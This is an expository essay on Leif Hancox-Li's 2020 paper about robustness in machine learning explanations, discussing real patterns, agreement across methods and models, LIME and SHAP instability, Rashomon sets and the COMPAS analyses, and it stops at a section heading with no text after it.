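# Leif Hancox-Li's "Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations: Does It Matter?"

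## What the paper claims, and what an explanation of a model can be about

*Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* (2020), by Leif Hancox-Li, is an eight-page philosophical paper on explanations of machine learning models. A machine learning model is a program that learns from past cases how to turn inputs into a prediction. Banks and hospitals act on such predictions, and the people affected often want to know why the model made them. By 2020 researchers had devised many methods for producing explanations but had written much less about what makes one explanation better than another.

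Hancox-Li proposes that robustness is desirable in an explanation to the extent that whoever wants the explanation also wants to find real patterns in the world. An explanation is robust if there are several at least partly independent ways of arriving at it. In the central case, several models that predict about equally well all lead to the same explanation. Someone who only wants to know how one particular program computed its output can accept an explanation that no other model supports. The paper therefore doesn't require every explanation to be robust, and Hancox-Li thinks it is probably "a fool's errand" to argue for a single set of standards for all purposes and audiences.

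Hancox-Li, then at the American bank Capital One, published the paper at the FAT* conference (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, now FAccT) in Barcelona in January 2020, on pages 640–647 of the proceedings. Hancox-Li had deposited a first preprint on 8 December 2019 and a final version on 19 December. The paper argues from the philosophy of science and from other researchers' existing results, and reports no experiments of its own.

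### Kinds of explanation

Suppose a bank trains a model on its past loans to estimate how likely an applicant is to default, and rejects one applicant because of that estimate. If the model is linear, it multiplies each input (income, card balance, years in the current job) by a fixed weight and adds the results. Anyone can see from the weights which inputs counted against the applicant, and by how much. Researchers call such a model interpretable. Its weights also provide a global explanation, since they apply to every applicant.

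A black-box model is too complex for that. Typical examples are random forests, which pool the votes of many decision trees, and deep neural networks. For such a model, the bank will usually build a simpler surrogate model that approximates the black box, and take from the surrogate what is called a post-hoc explanation. Some surrogates approximate the black box over its whole range. Others do so only for cases similar to one applicant's, which gives a local explanation.

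LIME and SHAP are the two local methods that matter most for the paper. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour near a single input. SHAP, which Hancox-Li calls "Shapley values", uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It treats the inputs as players who join the team one at a time, and credits each input with the average change in the model's output when that input joins, over every possible order of joining.

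A counterfactual explanation instead describes what would have happened if the inputs had been different. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if the card balance had been 3,000 dollars rather than 8,000.

### Four things to explain

Philosophers call what an explanation is about its explanandum. Hancox-Li traces much of the disagreement over what makes an explanation good to unstated differences about the explanandum, and lists four possible explananda without claiming that the list is complete. The first is the model's behaviour near a given input. The second is the whole mapping from inputs to outputs. The third is why a given input led to its outcome and what change would lead to a different one, without considering the model's inner mechanism. The fourth is how the model captures real patterns in the data, which involves the model's relation to the world as well as the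 model itself.

One sentence about the loan, such as "your card balance was the main reason for your rejection", can explain some of these well and others badly. If the black box's output depends strongly on card balance for applicants like this one, the sentence is a good local explanation. It may still be false of the whole mapping, because the output may hardly depend on the balance for richer applicants. It also gives the applicant no figure to aim for. The counterfactual explanation does give a figure, and it can be exactly right about the model while revealing nothing about repayment. An applicant who borrows from a cousin to clear the card will get the loan but be no more likely to repay it. The sentence may also explain the fourth explanandum badly, because the model may rely on the balance only because high balances tend to accompany irregular incomes in this bank's records.

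Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) quantified this conflict in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* by comparing two versions of SHAP, which differ in how they treat inputs whose values are not yet known. The interventional version breaks the statistical link between known and unknown inputs. For a linear model, it gives input *i* the score β*ᵢ*(x*ᵢ* − μ*ᵢ*), the weight times the input's difference from its average. The observational version keeps the link, so knowing one input also changes the expected values of the others.

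A loan model that uses only the card balance, with a weight of 1, shows the effect. The records also include a count of late bills, which the model ignores. Both quantities are normally distributed, measured in standard deviations from the average, and have a correlation of 0.8. The applicant is one unit above average on both. The interventional score is then 1 for the balance and 0 for the late bills. In the observational version, the late bills contribute 0.8 if they are added first, because they predict a balance of 0.8, and nothing if they are added second. Their score is the average, 0.4, which leaves 0.6 for the balance. Two fifths of the total is therefore attributed to an input the model never uses. That is a mistake if the question is what the program did, but useful information if the question is which facts about people go together with default.

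Chen and colleagues tested both versions on data. Using records from LendingClub, a lending site, they ranked each applicant's features by score and reset them to the average one after another. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default far more. For a linear model this was nearly guaranteed, since resetting a feature changes the output by exactly its interventional score. Their other test used gene activity in leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes chosen at random out of 1,000, plus noise, and fitted a model that keeps only a few inputs. Here the observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. Both results depend on the type of model, and the researchers knew which genes mattered only because they had simulated the response. But the results support the conditional form of Hancox-Li's thesis, since the kind of explanation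 that worked better for the loan applicant worked worse for the geneticist.

### Real patterns and objectivity

The term "real patterns" comes from Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991), which counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than listing every data point. For example, suppose a frame of 900 black and white dots shows vertical bars with some random specks. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. One could instead send "ten rows of ninety: ten black, ten white, and so on" with a list of exceptions. If this second message is shorter, the bars are a real pattern in the data, whether or not anyone has noticed them. As the specks multiply, the list of exceptions grows until the second message is no shorter than the first, and the bars no longer count as a real pattern. By the same test, "people who repaid earlier loans mostly repay later ones" is a real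 pattern in a bank's records if it shortens the description of who repaid. Hancox-Li adds that the term covers large-scale regularities, and that machine learning is more likely to find these than microscopic ones.

The definition is more permissive than the paper's use of it might suggest. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who see different patterns in the same data and bet on the next item. Jones uses a simple rule with many errors, and Brown uses a complicated one with few. Both may get rich, and there may then be no ground for calling one right and the other wrong. Two good loan models, one built around payment history and the other around income, could differ in the same way, and their disagreement would not prove that either pattern was an artefact. Agreement across models therefore cannot be a requirement for a pattern to be real. It can still be evidence that a pattern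 is real, because methods with different weaknesses are unlikely to go wrong in the same way, and Hancox-Li claims only this.

The paper defines "objectivity" narrowly, as the degree to which an explanation sheds light on patterns in the world, and sets aside the word's other meanings in a footnote. Hancox-Li sees a threat to objectivity when several explanations are about equally good in other respects and someone presents only one of them as correct. Jones and Brown pose no such threat as long as each admits that the other exists.

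### When real patterns matter

The thesis starts from a remark by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), who studied robustness across inputs in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. Robustness in this sense means that similar inputs should get similar explanations. They describe an image classifier that responds both to the object in a picture and to noise in the background, and ask whether an explanation should include the noisy pixels. It probably should if the goal is to trace outputs back to inputs, as in debugging, but an explanation meant to help us understand the phenomenon behind the pictures should include only what the model uses consistently. Hancox-Li adopts this distinction and extends it to robustness across methods and models.

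Hancox-Li's first example of a purpose for which real patterns matter is science. A model of patient records can suggest a hypothesis for physicians to investigate, but this is a poor use of their time if the hypothesis depends on which of several hundred good models someone happened to choose. Real patterns also matter for improving a model, because the next version may need a new kind of data or a new way of combining inputs, and a feature that matters only in the current version is a bad guide to either. They matter for fairness too, because a rejected applicant is likely to take the explanation as a justification of the decision.

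Real patterns in the world may not matter to a programmer who is checking that a model's outputs follow from its mathematics. Whether they matter for accountability depends on what accountability means. An accurate account of the bank's program is enough if accountability means telling customers how the program handled their data. But if the program must rest on a sound understanding of who repays, the explanation has to describe real patterns.

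Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, make nearly the same distinction, between auditing a model and learning from it. They illustrate the latter by predicting the mathematics grades of Portuguese pupils. In a linear model with one input, each extra mark in Portuguese goes with 0.77 of a mark in mathematics. A neural network with all the inputs cuts the squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but none of its internal weights corresponds to anything about pupils. So they query the network as a whole. They average its predictions over pupils with the same Portuguese grade, then estimate how far the resulting curve would move if the network had been trained on different data. It would hardly move between grades 8 and 17, out of 20, but could move a good deal outside that range, where there are few pupils. This measures robustness across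 retrained models, though the method assumes that the learning procedure is right on average, which nobody can check.

### Does a purely predictive project need them?

Hancox-Li also makes the bolder claim that a modeller who cares only about accuracy still has reason to want real patterns. Data scientists work by revising flawed versions of a model, and compatibility with reality helps narrow down the revisions worth trying. Later experiments bear on this claim, though most test the narrower idea that knowing the causes of an outcome, or its truly relevant inputs, leads to better predictions.

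The least encouraging evidence comes from Nastl and Hardt's 2024 study, *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, which covers 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. For each task, they picked out the inputs that research identifies as causes of the outcome. In every task, models that used all available inputs predicted better than models restricted to the causes, both in the original population and in new ones. Adding effects of the outcome, such as high blood pressure in the diabetes task, also improved predictions. But the link between diabetes and high blood pressure is a real pattern. The study is evidence against restricting predictive models to causes, which Hancox-Li never proposed.

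It also matters how much the world changes between training and use. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined three of the 16 tasks and found that many of the supposed causes had changed their relation to the outcome from one population to the next, while many non-causal inputs had not. In their own small simulation, the model with all inputs performed best unless they reversed the non-causal relations in the test data, in which case the model with only the cause did. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) proved a related limit for linear regression. A modeller with *n* labelled cases from the new population can exploit partial causal knowledge only if the candidate models' errors there differ by at least roughly the logarithm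 of the number of candidates divided by *n*. Below that, no procedure can reliably pick the better model. Large changes in the world tend to produce large differences between the candidates.

Finding out which inputs matter is also difficult. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026) built 3,450 artificial tasks in which they knew the smallest set of inputs that carries all the information about the outcome. Giving a model only that set reduced its error by a median of 35% for ridge regression, a linear method that keeps every input, but by only 2% for LASSO, which already discards inputs. When algorithms had to discover the set from data, most of the benefit disappeared. One of the three algorithms tested finished 9.4% of the tasks with 80 inputs and none with 100. Dropping a relevant input also did more harm than keeping an irrelevant one,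 so it is risky to prune a model based on an explanation.

On this evidence, "needs" is too strong. If a lender's applicants next year will resemble this year's, it can train its model on every column of its data and lose little by not asking which patterns are real, though it has more reason to ask if it is about to open in another country. None of the four studies tests Hancox-Li's proposal. A test would give data scientists robust explanations and check whether their next model improves.

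### The objection from causality

The arguments for robustness come from scientific modelling, where scientists usually want to find causes. Most machine learning models are "purely predictive and not causal", a phrase Hancox-Li takes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. Why should a standard from scientific modelling apply to machine learning?

Hancox-Li replies partly with the point about improving predictions, which has the limits just given. More interestingly, Hancox-Li also denies that models divide neatly into the causal and the merely predictive. A decision tree may show that two inputs interact strongly, and so suggest a hypothesis to test by other means, even though hardly anything in the world works like a decision tree. If the same interaction appears across many good models, the two inputs may share a common cause or be proxies for things that are causally connected. Hancox-Li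 compares such models to the phenomenological models of physics, which describe a system's large-scale behavior without deriving it from underlying processes, and which have often helped physicists find deeper theories.

This seems right for hypotheses, but it does not justify intervening. Freiesleben and colleagues state that, without further assumptions, such inferences reveal only associations, and an association isn't shown to be causal just because it appears in every good model. The bank may find that every model it tries predicts more reliable repayment from applicants with long-held accounts, but it cannot conclude that making people keep their accounts would make them repay.

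Hancox-Li also appeals to philosophers who accept non-causal explanations in science, which cite a constraint on a system instead of a chain of events. For example, a bank with funds for 100 loans and 300 applicants will refuse 200 of them, whatever led each one to apply. The shortage of funds explains the 200 refusals without citing the cause of any particular one. But a list of feature scores does not state such a constraint, so the appeal helps only if someone can show which constraint a given set of scores reflects, and the paper offers no example.

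## Why agreement between methods is taken as a sign of reality

The link between robustness and reality comes from population biology, where any model simple enough to use is false in some respect. A faithful model of several interacting species might need 100 simultaneous equations, and some of its quantities could each take a lifetime to measure. Biologists therefore simplify, but then they cannot be sure whether a result reflects the biology or the simplification. *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) proposed treating the same problem with several models that simplify it differently but share one biological assumption. If the models still lead to similar results, they give what Levins called a robust theorem, which he summarized as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

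Levins's main example was the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions. One of his models allowed only two kinds of environment, and another allowed a continuous range. He used both to work out which population would be best adapted. Because both ignored genetics, he added a third model with a simple genetic mechanism, and it supported the same conclusion.

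Levins also gave a case where agreement misleads. Two quite different models implied that species with a higher growth rate have smaller average populations. He traced both results to the same unintended feature of the equations, which is that a high growth rate also makes an oversized population crash faster. A small change reverses the conclusion. If outside predators remove a share *p* of the population per unit of time, the population settles at *K*(1 − *p*/*r*), where *r* is the growth rate and *K* is the number the environment can support, so a higher growth rate gives a larger population.

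Philosophers later generalised the method. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, treated it as one way of "triangulating" on a phenomenon by several means, as we do when we both see and touch an object. Weisberg (2006), in *Robustness Analysis*, clarified the structure of robust theorems, in which a certain result follows, other things being equal, if a certain core structure is present. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, illustrate this with climate models, many of which include the effect of greenhouse gases. This supports the view that these gases contribute to real warming.

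In *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010) applied the idea to economics, where it is usually hard to tell which idealisations do harm. Their notion of derivational robustness, which concerns different ways of deriving a theorem, is the basis for Hancox-Li's definition of a robust explanation. Hancox-Li replaces theorems with explanations, treating an explanation as a result of a modelling process.

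This reasoning is somewhat harder to apply to machine learning. Levins could write down the assumption his models shared, but Freiesleben and Grote point out that machine learning models are opaque, which makes their common properties hard to find. They also note that data scientists with several good models typically merge them to predict better instead of studying what they have in common.

### Three reasons, and the assumption of independence

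Hancox-Li draws on this literature for three reasons to trust agreement. One is that agreement can show that a result does not depend on a doubtful assumption. A linear loan model assumes that every extra thousand dollars of card balance adds the same amount to the estimated risk, while a decision tree assumes that risk jumps at certain thresholds. Both assumptions are probably false. But if both models rank the balance as the most important input, the ranking does not depend on either assumption. Kuorikoski and colleagues concluded in an earlier version of their argument, *Economics as robustness analysis* (2007), that showing such an assumption to be false does not then count against the result.

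Another reason is protection against errors in the data. If an explanation stays the same when the applicant's income changes by 200 dollars, a recording error of that size wouldn't change it either.

The remaining reason is probabilistic. In a single chain of reasoning, every step has to be right, so the chances of error roughly add up. If five steps each fail with probability 0.04, the chain fails with probability of about 0.18. When several independent methods reach the same result, all of them have to fail for it to be unreliable, so the probabilities multiply. If three such methods each fail with probability 0.2, the probability that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. Three mediocre methods can therefore be more reliable together than one good method that fails with probability 0.05.

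Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the methods fail independently. Suppose there is also a 0.1 chance of a shared fault that makes all three fail. The probability that all fail becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008, or about 0.107, which is thirteen times the earlier figure. Adding more methods hardly helps, because the probability can't fall below 0.1.

The shared fault matters more to someone who has already seen the methods agree. Suppose each method answers yes or no to whether card balance matters, and a failed method gives the wrong answer. Without the shared fault, all three are right with probability 0.512 and all wrong with probability 0.008, so a unanimous answer is wrong about 1.5% of the time. With the shared fault, those probabilities become 0.461 and 0.107, and a unanimous answer is wrong about 19% of the time. Agreement is still evidence, because each method alone would now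 be wrong 28% of the time, but it is much weaker evidence than it would be if the methods failed independently.

Models trained on the same data can share its faults. If the bank's staff entered missing card balances as zero, every model trained on those records will inherit the mistake. In a footnote, Hancox-Li calls the question of what makes methods independent "complex" and leaves it to future work to say in what sense the many almost equally accurate models of one dataset are independent, or partly so. Yet these models are the paper's central case. According to a later reply to critics by Kuorikoski and colleagues, the philosophers Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova had already raised the same problem for scientific models, arguing that they are rarely independent in the way the method requires.

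### Does agreement count as evidence at all?

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober made a more basic objection in 1993. Levins (1993) sets out their three cases in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*. If we know that one of the models is true and all of them imply a result, the result is true. If we know that all the models are false, their agreement does not make the result true. If we don't know whether any of them is true, their agreement proves nothing. Orzack and Sober worried that robustness offered a way to reach truth without observation.

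Levins replied that models are usually partly true, and that comparing them shows which part a result depends on. The models share a core *C* but differ in their other assumptions, *V*₁, *V*₂ and so on. If *C* with *V*₁ implies a result *R*, and *C* with *V*₂ also implies *R*, then *C* implies *R* whenever either assumption holds. If the *V*s cover every admissible alternative, *C* implies *R* by itself. Scientists use observation both to choose the core and to test what follows from it.

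Hancox-Li mentions the objection in a footnote and replies that it is less of a worry for machine learning, because the models that yield the explanations are built on empirical data. This answers the charge that no observations are involved. In Levins's scheme, however, the training data belong to *C*, because every model shares them. Agreement across the bank's models then shows that a pattern follows from the bank's records whichever type of model the bank fits. The bank would need other records to find out whether these are a good guide to borrowers in general.

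The critics are also less isolated than the footnote suggests. Lehtinen (2018), in *Derivational robustness and indirect confirmation*, lists several philosophers who deny that robustness analysis confirms anything. Lehtinen reads even Weisberg, who defends robustness analysis, as holding that it can contribute to confirmation only in combination with other support.

Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, examines Jonah Schupbach's recent account of when agreement between methods confirms a hypothesis. On this account, a new method adds support if it rules out a rival explanation of the earlier results. For example, when Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water in 1827, one possible explanation was a sexual drive in the pollen. But inorganic particles turned out to move the same way, which ruled out that explanation and supported Einstein's later one, that molecules were colliding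 with the grains.

Harris accepts this account for such experiments but argues that it fails when models with incompatible assumptions about the world are used to show that their shared result is true of the world. Someone comparing two such models may think that at most one can be right except by luck, in which case their agreement can't be explained by both tracking the truth. Or they may think that the conflicting assumptions don't affect the result, but then the second model was bound to repeat the first and has ruled nothing out.

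Agreement may still be evidence for some other reason, and Harris uses a murder inquiry to show when. In Room A, only one person saw the murder, and the rest can only guess or lie. Agreement helps the detective here because the more people name the same suspect, the more likely it is that the witness is among them. In Room B, either everybody saw the murder or nobody did, and they have all committed to giving the same answer, so after hearing one of them, the detective learns nothing from the others.

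Suppose Room A holds one truthful witness and three people who guess between two equally likely suspects. If one person names the first suspect, the probability that he is guilty is 5/8. It rises to 6/8 after two people name him, 7/8 after three and 1 after all four. But if there is only an even chance that the room contains a witness, and otherwise all four people guess, four matching answers raise the probability to only 3/4.

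The bank's models are like Room B in that they will all repeat any fault in the records. They are more like Room A in that they make conflicting assumptions about how risk depends on income or debt, except that nobody knows whether any of the models is adequate. Harris similarly argues that this defence of agreement requires some idea of what an adequate model could look like and of how well the chosen models cover the possibilities.

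### Agreement across inputs, methods and models

Hancox-Li uses "robust" for three different relations. The formal definition is about reaching an explanation by several explanation methods. The discussion of LIME and SHAP is about whether similar inputs get similar explanations. In the paper's summary, Hancox-Li asks that several models with similar predictions converge on one explanation. Freiesleben and Grote distinguish such relations by naming both what should stay stable and what varies. In all three cases the explanation should stay stable, while the explanation method, the input or the model varies.

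These kinds of agreement protect against different mistakes. If an explanation stays the same across nearby inputs, it is unlikely to be due to a small measurement error. If LIME and SHAP agree, the explanation is probably not a quirk of either method, which is a reason to believe it is true of this model. Only agreement across models suggests that the explanation does not depend on which model the bank chose, and this matters most for identifying real patterns.

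An explanation can pass two of these tests and fail the other. Suppose one linear loan model uses only the card balance and another uses only the number of late bills, and the two predict equally well because these quantities are closely correlated. Within each model, the explanation changes smoothly from one applicant to the next, and LIME and the interventional version of SHAP will both attribute the predictions to the one input the model uses. But the explanation changes from the card balance to the late bills when the first model is replaced with the second.

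### The 2018 experiments on LIME and SHAP

Hancox-Li's evidence on nearby inputs comes from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who measured how far an explanation can move when the input moves slightly. For an input *x*, they searched among inputs *x*′ within a distance of 0.1 for the one that maximises

‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)‖ / ‖*x* − *x*′‖,

where *f*(*x*) is the list of feature scores that the method gives for *x*. For example, if two applicants are 0.05 apart on the scaled inputs and their scores for balance and income are (0.6, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.4), the scores are 0.5 apart and the ratio is 10. No value of the ratio is ideal in itself, so the researchers used it only to compare methods.

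They first explained two simple classifiers on artificial data with two inputs. LIME and SHAP were stable for a linear classifier. For a small neural network, their explanations varied considerably between some neighbouring points and often contradicted each other. They then trained random forests on several standard datasets and, for each of a random sample of test cases, searched for the nearby point whose explanation differed most. In one housing dataset they found two almost identical cases with very different explanations. COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend, has categories as inputs, so small continuous changes make little sense. For that dataset they compared pairs among about 600 real test cases.

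With images, they could also test five methods that either need access to a network's internals or cover up parts of the picture. Adding slight noise to pictures of handwritten digits barely changed the network's predictions but affected the explanations from all seven methods, LIME's most of all. The search tried only 40 neighbours for LIME and SHAP, compared with 200 for the others, because these two were slow to run. The shorter search doesn't explain LIME's poor result, since it can only find a lower maximum. In another test, a network gave two nearly indistinguishable pictures of a bull mastiff probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but the maps of which pixels mattered looked very different.

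These results cover 2018 software and deliberately chosen worst cases, so they do not show how often an ordinary applicant would get an unstable explanation. Each result also involves only one trained model.

This matters for Hancox-Li's proposed remedy. Right after calling the multiplicity of good models a problem, the paper says that techniques for finding robust explanations are emerging, and cites self-explaining neural networks, another proposal by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola. These networks produce explanations along with their predictions. According to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, their training uses a slight generalisation of the ratio above, which compares explanations of nearby inputs within one network. This criterion does not compare different networks, so two self-explaining networks could each give perfectly stable explanations and still disagree about why the bank should reject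 the same applicant.

### Should a faithful explanation be stable?

Hancox-Li has three worries about the instability of LIME and SHAP. First, measurements have limited precision, so a harmless error in recording an income could change the explanation entirely. Second, we normally expect a black box to treat neighbouring inputs in similar ways, especially when it gives them the same output, so very different explanations cast doubt on whether the method has captured the model. Hancox-Li adds that we can't use the black box to check which of two conflicting explanations describes it better, because LIME and SHAP imitate only its inputs and outputs. Third, similar things in the world usually have similar explanations, apart from a few chaotic systems, so unstable explanations are poor evidence of real patterns.

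An objection from Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, applies to the worry about capturing the model. They describe a decision tree that first splits on whether a certain feature is above or below 3. Two otherwise identical inputs, with values of 2.99 and 3.01 for that feature, go down different branches, where the tree is likely to use entirely different features. A correct explanation of the tree should therefore differ between them, and a method that gave both the same explanation would be stable but wrong.

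The difficulty remains even when the outputs are equal. Suppose the feature is the age of the applicant's bank account in years, and the tree uses card balance for newer accounts and income for older ones. It may give both applicants a 10% risk of default, one because of a low balance and the other because of a high income. Hancox-Li notes that combining many trees tends to smooth out such jumps, so the objection is weaker for a random forest, but it still applies to single trees.

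The worry about real patterns still holds in this example, which helps to explain it. Little changes for a borrower on the day an account turns three. If the explanation changes completely at that point, it may be faithful to the tree and so show that this part of the tree does not match the world. But some thresholds are real, such as when a benefit stops at a certain income and changes someone's ability to repay overnight. Instability is therefore a reason to look for such a threshold, and it counts against a real pattern mainly when nobody can find one.

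Zhou and colleagues add that slowly varying explanations are easier to understand whether or not they are correct. People may therefore prefer stable explanations for a reason unrelated to truth.

### Methods that agree and are all wrong

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, start from the same tradition, including Levins's remark about independent lies, but do not cite Hancox-Li. They argue that agreement between explanation methods is necessary but not sufficient for trust, because people usually have no correct explanation to compare them with, and methods that agree may all be wrong. They therefore set conditions for each method as well as for the group.

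Each method must first be stable, giving similar explanations for similar cases, and must also give different explanations for clearly different cases. It makes sense to ask whether several methods with the same goal, such as explaining one decision, produce the same explanation only after each method meets these conditions. The condition about different cases applies to the group too. Without it, two methods that gave "low income" as the reason for every rejection would pass, since they would be perfectly stable and in perfect agreement. Some different cases may rightly share an explanation, so Schuster and Boge also offer a weaker version of the condition, which requires only that different cases be unlikely to share one.

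Schuster and Boge do not run any experiments, but they point to failures in earlier work. In one study, saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier, looked very similar for trained networks and for untrained ones with random settings. Other researchers found that LIME and SHAP rarely agreed. Such failures are good reasons to distrust these methods. As Schuster and Boge acknowledge, it is not yet known how strongly passing the tests correlates with being correct. That could be measured only where the right explanation is known.

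Schuster and Boge's conditions also apply to whole models, where they may conflict with Hancox-Li's proposal. The conditions require similar models to get similar explanations and distinct models to get distinct ones, so the result depends on how similarity is measured. Schuster and Boge suggest that comparing the models' outputs is usually enough. By that measure, the loan model that uses card balance and the one that uses late bills are similar if they give most applicants nearly the same risk, and should get similar explanations, much as Hancox-Li wants. But Schuster and Boge also allow measures that take a model's internal design into account. By such a measure, the two models may count as distinct and would then have to get different explanations, which Hancox-Li calls a lack of robustness.

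## Equally good models with different explanations, and who chooses between them

Two models can predict loan repayment equally well and still have different explanations for rejecting the same applicant. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon Effect in 2001, after an Akira Kurosawa film in which four witnesses give different accounts of one encounter. For many datasets, one can build a large number of models that predict about equally well but differ greatly in internal structure. Hancox-Li treats this as a lack of robustness, where robustness means agreement across models.

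Together these models form a Rashomon set, which Dong and Rudin (2019), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, define as

*R* = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ (1 + ε) × *L*(*f*₀) }.

Here *F* is a class of models, such as all linear models, and *L*(*f*) is the error of model *f* on the data. The model in the class with the smallest error is *f*₀, and ε is a tolerance that the researcher chooses. If the smallest error is 0.200 and the tolerance is 0.05, every model with an error of up to 0.210 belongs to the set. Some researchers add ε to the smallest error instead of multiplying that error by 1 + ε. Either way, a larger tolerance can add models to the set but not remove any, so an explanation that holds for every model in a small set may not hold for every model in a larger one.

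### Two copies of one column

Equally good models can have different explanations, as a constructed example shows. Suppose a bank has two figures for each applicant's card balance, one from its own files and one from a credit bureau, and they always match. The bank wants to predict the amount overdue a year later, which equals the balance plus random noise. The balance is measured in standard deviations from its average. A linear model with weights (1, 0) uses only the bank's figure, one with weights (0, 1) uses only the bureau's, and one with weights (0.5, 0.5) averages them. All three make the same prediction for every applicant.

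A common way to measure a feature's importance is to shuffle its column, so that each applicant gets someone else's value, and see how much the error rises. For linear models, Dong and Rudin give a formula for the rise in squared error. If the bank's column has weight *w* and the bureau's has weight 1 − *w*, the rise is 2*w*² for the bank's column and 2(1 − *w*)² for the bureau's.

| Weights | Shuffle the bank's column | Shuffle the bureau's column | Shuffle both as a pair |
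|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| (3, −2) | 18 | 8 | 2 |

The last row is an odd model, but its weights also add up to 1, so it makes the same predictions as the others. The data therefore don't determine the importance of either column, which can be anything from zero upwards, but the importance of the pair is always 2. This means a coarser explanation can be robust when a finer one is not. Across these models, "card debt predicts the amount overdue" is a robust explanation, but "the bureau's figure predicts the amount overdue" is not.

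Hancox-Li suspects that something similar happens in many real cases. When features interact in complicated ways, one model can use some features to reproduce what another model gets from different features. The two models' explanations are then different views of the same phenomenon.

The example also shows how agreement can be misleading. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, would choose (0.5, 0.5) every time. Two analysts who used it would agree that the columns matter equally, but only because they chose the same penalty.

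More data would not help here, since the columns always match, but it often helps when features are merely correlated. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, compared the SHAP scores of well-performing models on five public datasets. With fewer than 128 cases, the scores varied widely between models, and they gradually converged as the sample grew. Some disagreement between good models therefore comes from having too little data.

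### Race and criminal history in Florida

Merging two features into one explanation works only if nobody needs to tell them apart, and in criminal justice people do. Journalists at ProPublica built a linear model of the scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Because their model depended on race, they concluded that COMPAS was racially biased. Dong and Rudin objected that another model might fit the scores just as well without using race.

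They used records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict who would reoffend within two years. The models used six yes-or-no features, including whether the defendant was black, was under 20, or had any prior crime. They then searched for the good models in two classes, logistic regressions and decision trees that use at most four features. To measure how much each model relied on a feature, they shuffled that feature's values and divided the model's error after shuffling by its error before. A ratio of 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature.

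Both classes contained good models that did not rely on race. Among the logistic models, the ratio for race went up to about 1.05 and the ratio for criminal history up to about 1.13. In the models that relied most on race, the ratio for criminal history was between 1.025 and 1.075. In those that relied most on criminal history, race mattered less. The decision trees showed a similar trade-off.

Hancox-Li uses this result as the main illustration of the Rashomon Effect. Picking one model in which race is unimportant doesn't show that race is unimportant in the data. This is right, but the effect is modest. Dong and Rudin describe the slope of the trade-off for logistic models as slight, and even the model that relied most on race lost only about 5% when they shuffled race. Some conclusions were also stable. Criminal history was the most important of the four features they plotted in both model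 classes, and only a few good logistic models did without it. The order of the less important features was less stable, since gender mattered more than age in the trees but less than age in the logistic models.

### Describing the whole set

Hancox-Li suggests giving people a summary of the different explanations, and mentions two tools for this. Dong and Rudin's variable importance cloud treats each good model as a point, with one coordinate for the importance of each feature. Nobody can picture a cloud in six dimensions, so they plot the features two at a time. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines the other tool, model class reliance, as the range from the lowest to the highest importance that a feature has across the good models.

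A range is easier to report but leaves out how one feature's importance depends on another's. In the example of the copied columns, the cloud shows that whenever one column has an importance of 0, the other has an importance of 2, so the bank can't ignore both. The ranges alone might suggest that it could, because each starts at 0.

Either tool can also show that an explanation is robust. In another of Dong and Rudin's experiments, logistic models predicted whether drivers would accept a coupon for a coffee shop. The ratio for never drinking coffee was between 1.19 and 1.31 in every good model, while the ratio for sunny weather was always 1.00. It's safe to say that never drinking coffee matters for these predictions and sunny weather doesn't, at least for models of this type.

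Fisher and colleagues applied their ranges to COMPAS, whose formula is secret, by studying a flexible class of models that predict its scores. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in those scores. This conclusion rests on the assumption that at least one good model in the class relies on these features as much as COMPAS does.

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, measured how often explanations of individual predictions differ within a Rashomon set. They trained 85 models on each of two datasets, Californian house prices and wine ratings, and kept the models whose squared error was within 15% of the lowest, which left 16 for houses and 27 for wine. They then compared the models in pairs on the same inputs. With SHAP, the two models had different top features in 10% of comparisons for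 houses and 12% for wine. With LIME, they differed in 3% for houses and less than 1% for wine.

Spieker and colleagues checked whether these disagreements reflected real differences between the models. If SHAP ranks income highest for one model and location highest for another, the first model should respond more strongly than the second to a change in income, and the second more strongly to a change in location. This pattern did not hold in 76% of the disagreements for houses and 66% for wine, which is close to what random scores would give. Many of the disagreements therefore seem to come from SHAP and not from the models. LIME's near-perfect agreement is not reassuring either, because LIME may miss differences between models, a question the researchers leave open. Their test is also undemanding, since it considers only the top feature and all 16 housing models are variants of one technique.

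### The dispute with Cynthia Rudin

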